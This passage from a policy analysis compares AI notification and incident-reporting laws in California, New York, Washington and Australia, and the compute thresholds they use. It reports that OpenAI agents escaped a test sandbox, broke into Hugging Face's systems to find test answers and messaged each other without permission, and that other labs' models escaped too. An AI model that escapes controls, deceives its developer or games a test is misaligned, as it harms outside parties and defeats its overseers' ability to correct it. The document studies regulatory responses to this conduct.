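In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" to shut models down, and would have clarified their liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* quotes him as calling the bill "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public". He then asked a group of experts for advice. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, followed with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

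The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same threshold as the 2023 federal order, 10^26 operations, but defines more clearly what counts toward it. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or other material changes. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts a training run in which it intends to use that much compute, so California avoids the EU's uncertainty about who counts as a provider before release. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

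Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

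The statute requires developers to publish this report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, although National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes it as due before deployment. A developer can therefore release the report and the model together. The report goes on the company's website, so state officials learn about the model when everyone else does.

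SB 53 covers limited releases. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If Claude Mythos Preview passed the compute threshold, Anthropic's release of it to cybersecurity partners in April 2026 would probably count, because the partners received it for security work. It was much less clear whether that release put the model on the market under the EU's rules.

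California does receive some information about unreleased models. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and announces in writing. They are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

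How much warning a summary gives depends partly on chance. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. If a company's summaries are due every 91 days, regardless of its launch plans, the probability that a due date falls within a 42-day period is about 46%. With six months of internal use, as for GPT-4, the office would normally receive about two summaries before launch. But SB 53 does not require a summary to name the model or give a planned release date.

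The duty also covers only assessments the company has made. But a large developer can't skip them, because SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses the risks of internal use, and to comply with that framework.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incidents involving unreleased models can count. But the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured, and other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialized. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would have to fit that category to be reportable.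 Advocates of stricter rules told CalMatters that they want a lower bar for this reason.

The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it withholds a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 1.4% of Heim and Koessler's $70 million estimate for the chips in a run of 10^26 operations. Because the penalty clause mentions only large developers, a frontier developer with less revenue apparently faces no fine under the act for failing to publish transparency reports or report incidents, though it is required to do both.

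*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better laws. According to the study, California still needs stronger evaluation, better information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research.

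So far, California has few ways to check what companies report. The attorney general can sue a company that ignored its framework, but SB 53 does not give officials a way to repeat a company's test and check the result. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but the enacted law does not include them.

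Some of the study's contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, Michael Chen works at the state office that receives the reports, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, works at OpenAI. They finished their work on the study before moving, so the moves are a reason to treat its conclusions with some care, but not to dismiss them.

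### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, developers would have had to test a model before deployment for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A smaller model could also count as a frontier model if its developer had spent more than $5 million distilling it from a larger one. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists a yearly independent audit and a duty to give two state bodies access to unredacted safety protocols.

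IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* adds that developers had to adopt those protocols before release. Officials could therefore have read how a company planned to handle a dangerous model, but not necessarily which model it would release or when.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The final version has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, differs from SB 53 mainly in what companies send to the state.

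| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Public report on a new model | By the time of deployment | By the time of deployment |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred |
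| Registration | None | Before operating in the state, renewed at least every two years |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's registration duty applies before release. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services called DIGIT. It opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and companies have until January 1 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

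The disclosure statement mainly describes the company, listing its names, addresses, major owners and three people officials can contact. A registered developer can train and release several new models without filing again, as long as those details stay the same.

DIGIT might be able to turn registration into an advance notification duty. The act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and a company has to renew it whenever there is a material change. If DIGIT asked for a list of frontier models in training, each new training run could require an updated statement. A developer could object that the items named in the act concern only the company's identity and ownership, so lawmakers can't have meant the office to collect training plans. The objection is serious, and there is no sign that DIGIT intends to ask for such a list.

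The RAISE Act also applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no explicit territorial limit, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A company could therefore leave an unreleased model out of its quarterly summaries to New York if nobody there works on it or uses it. The model would come under the act once customers in New York got access.

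New York has also opened a center at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports $55 million in funding for the center. The center may develop the expertise to test models, but the RAISE Act does not require developers to give it access to them. For unreleased models, it will probably depend on voluntary agreements, as CAISI does.

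Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It has similar requirements and, from 2028, adds independent audits of whether companies meet their safety obligations. An auditor may find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, which a state official reading the company's website could easily miss. But a company could release a dangerous model and still pass the audit if its framework allowed the release. The law does not appear to require companies to notify the state before release or to give state officials access to models.

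### The recommendations to California's governor

Newsom returned to some of the ideas in SB 1047 after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked other organizations in 2026. On September 18 he ordered two state agencies to work with outside experts on recommendations for a stronger law. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that they were to consider placing independent evaluators inside the companies and requiring a kill switch.

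Newsom released the recommendations on November 18. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed private organizations would carry out the tests. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that these organizations would get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings.

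Under this plan, officials could learn about a model from its evaluator while the company was still training it, even without a separate notice before release. They would still depend on the evaluator's competence and independence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they keep getting work. The experts therefore want California to consider assigning evaluators to companies. That would address part of the problem, but an evaluator might still hope to work for the same company elsewhere.

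The state could also order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. This is an emergency power, so a company could probably still release a model that worried officials but posed no imminent threat.

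Other recommendations would give the state more information about work inside the companies. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could also limit the use of AI to design new AI. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, who may know about models the state does not know about.

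None of this is law yet. Legislators can propose bills when they return on December 7, 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Mandatory testing would probably take longer because the state still has to set up a system for approving evaluators. Under Newsom's September order, officials have until May 1, 2027 to publish criteria for verification organizations and until December 1, 2027 to complete key work on a registry of auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

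### Four proposals for a federal law

In Washington, the main proposals are a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the FRONTIER Act in the House, a draft that Senate leaders were negotiating in September 2026, and a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The table gives answers to the five questions for each, as far as public information allows.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
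|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, adjustable by rule | The most advanced capabilities, with no public definition | Very large training runs, plus high AI revenue or research spending |
| Notice before release | No fixed date, but developers must join a testing program before deployment | None apparent | Not public | None apparent |
| Information for the government | Code, training data, weights and other details on request | Incident reports, alongside a public safety framework | Not public | Incident reports, alongside public safety plans and reports on new models |
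| Access to the model | Testing by the Department of Energy | Reviews by licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | In dispute | Reviews by registered private evaluators |
| Power over a release | Ban on deployment by developers that do not take part | None apparent | Government can block a release, and the company can go to court | Only a federal judge can halt a model |

Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile states. A developer that deployed a system without taking part, or without handing over material officials requested, would be fined at least $1 million a day. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

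The bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a system even if the results alarmed officials. Officials would have some control over timing, because a developer could not legally deploy until it had supplied any weights they had requested. But the bill does not guarantee them a minimum testing period once they have the weights.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), which relies partly on the sponsors' summary, an under secretary of commerce would write the rules, evaluate incident reports and license private verifiers. Large developers would publish safety frameworks similar to those California requires, and the very largest would hire verifiers to continually examine their governance,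 monitoring and safeguards.

If a verifier found a serious problem before launch, the company would learn about it in time to act. The government could withhold a license from a careless verifier, but apparently not from a dangerous model. Congress could require verifiers to warn the Commerce Department, as Anthropic proposes in its own draft.

The Senate draft would change the government's position the most. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the draft with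 Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

Officials would struggle to block a model before release without notice and some access, so the negotiators would have to decide how officials find out about a model in time. The aides said the extent of the government's power was still under discussion, and the senators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The negotiators had not published a text when Reuters reported the talks in September.

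Anthropic's draft would limit government intervention much more. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the draft builds on a framework that the company published in June 2026. That framework covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department.

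Only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The judge could halt the model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that the incidents disclosed so far have not caused harm on that scale. The department could still act because the test covers foreseeable harm, but it would have to convince a judge of a danger that has no precedent.

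Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits. Under its draft, the officials who forced Fable 5 offline in June would have needed to persuade a judge that a jailbreak Anthropic considered minor created a billion-dollar risk. The company can fairly answer that a judge would have made the government produce the evidence it never published. But the draft would also make it harder to stop a dangerous model when the danger is difficult to prove in a few days.

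Anthropic's draft would also leave a model available until the department won in court, whereas California's recommendations would keep it off while the developer argued for its return. A short wait may be acceptable for a model that runs on the company's own computers, since the company can still switch it off after a ruling. For an open-weight model, the department would need a ruling before release, and without advance notice it might not know to ask for one.

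### Congress and the states after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that the current Congress does not pass will lapse when the new one convenes in January 2027, so the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act would then have to be reintroduced. Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which weakens the group that was negotiating the Senate draft.

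Trahan was already revising the FRONTIER Act in November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and impose disclosure and audit duties on companies that let AI develop its successors largely by itself. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The reported changes would give officials more information about unreleased models, but do not include a general duty to notify officials before release or a power to block a release.

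Anthropic's proposal was still an early private draft in November, and Baker Botts describes it as one of several competing proposals. Other groups want more government power. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reports and authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Scott Wiener, who won Nancy Pelosi's seat in the House, has promised to introduce an AI safety bill there.

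Winning both houses does not give Democrats enough votes to override a presidential veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, about 31 and 11 more than Democrats would have. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters. A bill would have a better chance if it had some Republican support or were attached to legislation that Trump wants. In November, lawmakers were trying to add AI chip export rules to the annual defense bill, but Lau and colleagues do not mention a similar effort for testing or notification.

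The states may therefore act first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. But a federal law could override state laws. The Senate draft would replace state AI laws, while Anthropic's would override some of those on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In December 2025, Trump also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker one, California could lose its quarterly summaries of internal risk without officials anywhere gaining access to models in exchange.

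### Australia's proposal

Australia's government announced on November 10, 2026 that it would legislate mandatory safety and security rules for frontier AI companies. The same day, it released the recommendations of a rapid review into an incident in which an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website that included a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman.

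Companies that want to operate in Australia would have to secure their models throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The announcement included no draft law or start date.

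The proposal does not yet answer most of the five questions. The government describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models "at the cutting edge of current technological capability", but it has not decided whether to use a compute threshold, a capability test or a revenue limit. The only notification duty it has announced is for incidents. It has not said whether an independent evaluation must happen before release, who would choose the evaluator, or whether the regulator could delay a launch.

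How much early access officials would get depends on what "allow independent evaluation" means. If the regulator could choose the evaluator and require a test before a model became available in Australia, the country would have stronger pre-release access than any US state now provides. If a company could satisfy the duty by hiring its own evaluator after launch, the rule would do little to give officials early warning. Piper Alderman expects arguments over how to balance meaningful scrutiny with companies' concerns about proprietary models and commercial secrets.

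The health website incident helps explain the emphasis on reporting. An AI agent can attack an Australian website from abroad, even if its developer has not released the model in Australia. If the agent was part of an internal test or training run, as in the Hugging Face attack, a notice due before an Australian launch might not have come in time. A duty to report the incident quickly would have helped the government more, if OpenAI knew what its agent had done.

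The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider requiring reports, with fixed deadlines, on misaligned behavior and on cyber incidents involving AI agents. Such a requirement could cover much more than California's definition of a critical safety incident, since it would not depend on anyone dying or on a catastrophic risk having materialized.

Another recommendation is to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. A parliamentary committee also supported "limited use" protections in October, under which the government could use voluntarily disclosed information against a company only in restricted circumstances. Such protection might encourage developers to report problems early, which Ben Murphy feared they would stop doing in the United States after the Fable 5 directive. It could also make it harder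 to penalize a company that reports something it should have prevented. The government has accepted the idea of exploring these protections, but its announcement about the new law did not include them.

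## Which models and moments the duties miss

Australia has not yet decided what will bring a model under its planned law. Legislators elsewhere have used a fixed amount of training compute, a measured capability, the size of the company or a public launch. Researchers have proposed a compute threshold that moves with the largest existing model. Each of these triggers misses some models, and a duty that begins shortly before release also misses anything a developer does with the model before then.

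### What each trigger can detect

Heim and Koessler explain why compute is only a crude guide to danger. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss usually comes with better abilities, which make the model more useful to attackers. But each of these relationships is imprecise. Some abilities appear suddenly as the loss falls, and the danger they pose depends on who wants to misuse them and how well society can defend itself.

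Heim and Koessler therefore want legislators to attach light duties to crude triggers and reserve burdensome ones for better measures. Notification is a light duty. A developer whose model is covered unnecessarily only has to send an e-mail, whereas an authority may hear nothing about a dangerous model below the threshold. This favours a low notification threshold, but the EU can't easily adopt one because its 10^25 FLOP threshold also triggers the much more burdensome duties to test a model and reduce its risks.

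A capability trigger, such as the secret hacking benchmark in the US order of June 2026, is more closely tied to the danger, but it works only once there is a model to test. Where developers run the tests themselves, they can also choose tests that favor them.

Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of the model. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could spend $70 million on the chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and still avoid California's heavier duties. China's duties apply to services offered to the public, regardless of size, but not to internal use.

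### How strong models stay below a compute threshold

Developers can improve an existing model with much less compute than they would need to train an equally good one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos examined several ways of doing this, including heavy fine-tuning. They based their proposed 15% cutoff for counting fine-tuning on experiments by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, which imply that a developer needs 14.4% more compute to cut a model's loss by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that is clearly not due to chance.

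Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher", can save more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a student may need as little as a tenth of the compute it would otherwise take to reach similar abilities, although the saving was 60% in one set of experiments they cite. A developer could train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, never release it, and sell a student trained with 5 × 10^24. In the EU, the teacher's compute would not count toward the student's total, and the developer could argue that the teacher never reached the market. The Commission might therefore receive no notice about either model.

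A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding new, untrained parts, which has saved between 20% and 76% of the compute in published experiments. Several of those experiments used small, old models such as GPT-2, so the savings may differ for frontier models.

Compute used to run a model doesn't count toward the thresholds either. A model can do better if it works longer on each question or tries many answers and picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per question can replace about 100 times the training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26, at least on some tasks. Using that much compute per question would be far too expensive for a popular chatbot, but a company with a few valuable research problems or an attacker with a single target might be able to afford it.

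GPT-5 shows that a stronger model can use less training compute than its predecessor even if nobody is trying to avoid a rule. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI focused on improving the model after pre-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern.

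A training-compute threshold set between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would have caught GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and missed GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. But the EU does not count failed experiments, so a developer can use more compute overall and still report a lower figure. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, so GPT-5 may be an exception.

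### How many models will pass each threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They estimated how fast the world's AI compute will grow (about fourfold a year), how much of it developers will use to train models for release, and how developers will divide that compute between large and small models. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two columns are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

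| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The latest counts cited, from Epoch AI in April 2025, are about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, above the median forecast but within the forecast interval. There appears to be no public count for 2026 to test the forecast further.

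Kumar and Manning found that their method reproduced the numbers for 2020 to 2023 within its intervals, but this is a weak test because they built the method with data from 2017 to 2023. The intervals also don't account for models missing from Epoch AI's database, which includes only notable models and so probably misses some. These omissions would make the estimates too low, while shrinking pre-training runs like GPT-5's could make them too high.

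The number of notices could differ from the forecast number of models, because some models will never be available in the EU and companies that modify someone else's model may also have to notify. But the workload will clearly grow. The news site The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the EU unit with the new enforcement powers had 36 people. The median forecasts imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, nearly one a week, and the unit would also have to keep watching the older ones.

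### Repairs and what they cost

The Commission could raise its threshold, which would cut the workload and spare smaller developers. Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods are a reason to lower it, since they let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. Cheaper chips add to the pressure to raise it. The amount of compute a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that continued, the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $19 million by 2028 instead of $70 million. Many more companies could then afford such a run, but the lower cost would not make the resulting models safer.

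A relative threshold would keep the workload steady, at around 15 new models a year. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator looks at the largest existing model and, for the next three months, applies the duty to any new model within a factor of ten of it. The regulator would have to know that model's size, which developers often keep secret. The duty could also stop covering models of a given size even though they were no safer than before. If the largest model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and a new model of 10^26 would be covered. If a competitor then trained one with 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 at the next update, and another developer could release a model of 10^26 without notifying the regulator.

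For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering every student whose teacher is above the threshold or making the threshold ten times lower for students. To enforce the first rule, officials would need to find out about teacher models that developers keep secret. The rule could also reach tiny developers, since a team of six built Orca, a small model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The second rule would lower a US threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP for students. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, this could raise the number of models covered by the end of 2028 from 81 to at most 165.

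Counting the compute used to run a model would be much harder to enforce. Hundreds of models already exceed 10^23 FLOP, and a developer can at any time change how long its model works on each question. The Commission can designate a particular model after testing it, which seems a better way to deal with this case, as long as officials know about the model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

None of these repairs would help if the duty applies only to models that a company plans to release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and had reduced the safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from agents running on a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI describes this model, Internal Model 1, as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the other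 agents ran on.

The agents were supposed to work without internet access, but they got around the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 10 and 13, mainly to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 and announced this the next day.

Public release did not cause the incident. Internal Model 1 was never public. Anyone could use Sol from July 9, but the copies involved were inside OpenAI and had weaker safeguards than the ones customers used. OpenAI had shown US officials Sol's capabilities before its launch, but limiting that launch did not restrict Internal Model 1.

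### Which notices would have warned an authority

The EU's notice would almost certainly not have covered Internal Model 1, because OpenAI did not mean to put it on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank Centre for European Policy, also points to the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release. Sol was on the market by the time of the attack, so OpenAI may have owed the AI Office a report about Sol's part in it, but only afterwards. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the Code of Practice's deadline for cybersecurity breaches as five days.

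The 2023 US order would have come closer, because it covered training runs whether or not the developer planned a release. OpenAI trained Internal Model 1 in May and June. If the proposed BIS rule had been in force and the model had exceeded 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI would have had to notify BIS on April 15, provided it had already settled its plans. BIS would have learned that the model was coming and how OpenAI protected its systems, but the tests that went wrong were still months away. The next notice would have been due on July 15, two days after the attack and five days before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

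California's summaries of risk from internal use could have covered the model too. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. A summary due between then and the attack might have included this. However, the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the messages or understand their importance, so whoever wrote the summary might not have known either.

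The attack probably did not qualify as a critical safety incident in California either, since only the category for deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents arguably deceived OpenAI, but that it would be hard to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the category also requires.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better, because the exception covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill,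 SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered it.

Even if the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it to report it. Counting from July 20, the report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after the company's public announcement. New York's 72-hour deadline, which was not yet in force, would also have fallen after the announcement.

China's filing system does not cover internal research. The voluntary US framework would have depended on OpenAI offering officials a model it didn't plan to release to anyone. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that no federal rule requires companies to report internal models or incidents. The BIS rule and California's summaries were therefore the only duties through which officials could have learned anything about Internal Model 1 before the attack, and neither would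 reliably have warned them of it.

### Reporting on models inside the company

Nobody outside these companies knows how often such escapes happen. KQED reports that the day before OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, it disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model that had escaped a test environment. TNW reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Other developers may have had no escapes, or may have had some that they didn't notice or disclose.

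OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Fortune, 2026). According to the commentator Goryachev, the company wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, as well as stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report regularly on their unreleased models, whatever their release plans. Regular reports would also remove an incentive to rush a risk assessment just before a launch. Arnold and Llerena warn that unless a law sets minimum requirements for these assessments, a company can avoid awkward findings by testing less. They would let a state agency adjust the rules as it learns which events matter, and let companies combine and anonymize some reports.

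These reports would be expensive for companies to write, and dangerous if leaked because they would describe the world's most capable models and their weaknesses. California already limits access to the reports on internal use to staff who need to know, according to the law's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. But Arnold and Llerena argue that some state laws protect reports so strictly that a state office may be unable to pass a warning to the federal agencies that could act on it.

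Regular reports also depend on what a company knows about its own systems. OpenAI had the most important clue in May but did not recognize it until July. A duty to report on internal models might have led someone to ask every research team about unauthorized behavior, but the company could just as easily have filed a quarterly report that left the clue out.

### Updates, limited previews and developers abroad

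A model can also change a lot after a developer has notified an authority. In the EU, one notice covers a model and its later improvements, and in China the company itself assesses an important update. Heim and Koessler suggest testing improved models periodically and whenever a version amounts to a new model family, but not testing every version, since developers fine-tune models constantly. This seems reasonable for small changes, but UK AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview changed substantially within a month, so the periodic tests would have to be frequent.

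Limited previews create a different gap, because a duty tied to general release may never apply to them. In May 2026, while the Commission was seeking access to Mythos Preview, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission would get access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP. California's transparency report requirement covers previews, but developers can publish the report on the same day they release the model.

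Developers abroad can fall outside a notification duty. As Kumar and Manning note, neither the EU nor the US would apply its rules to a model that is available only in another country. This gap matters more for a model whose weights people can copy than for a closed model that stays in that country. Epoch AI expects any ability of the leading models to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. A notice about a closed American model may therefore be an authority's best early warning of what a foreign open-weight model will be able to do, even if the foreign developer never sends a notice.

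The table sets out what each duty or arrangement covers and what it leaves out.

| Case | Trigger | Moment of notice | Models and moments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Within two weeks, counted from planning under the guidelines | Efficient or distilled models below the threshold unless designated, research models not meant for the market, later versions |
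| 2023 US order and proposed BIS rule, never final | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Strong general models below 10^26, developers abroad |
| China's filing | A generative AI service for the public | Before launch in practice | Internal use, weights published without a service, most updates |
| US framework of June 2026, voluntary | A secret benchmark for hacking ability | When the developer chooses | Models that nobody submits, models dangerous only in other fields |
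| CAISI and UK AISI agreements, voluntary | Major new models from companies that cooperate | By arrangement | Other developers, research models that a company keeps to itself |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | 10^26 FLOP, plus $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Public report by deployment, summaries of internal risk about every three months | Models below 10^26, internal use at smaller developers, and any model that a summary does not name |
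| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 FLOP | No fixed date, but before deployment | Models below 10^26, and apparently internal use |

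## Whether notice without access gives regulators leverage

When a duty covers a model, the authority gets a notice, but in most of these regimes everything after that is optional. The EU's AI Office may ask for documents or access, and the 2023 US order gave officials reports but not access to the models for testing. Supporters of light duties can still reasonably argue that notice alone is worth having.

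### What an authority gains from notice alone

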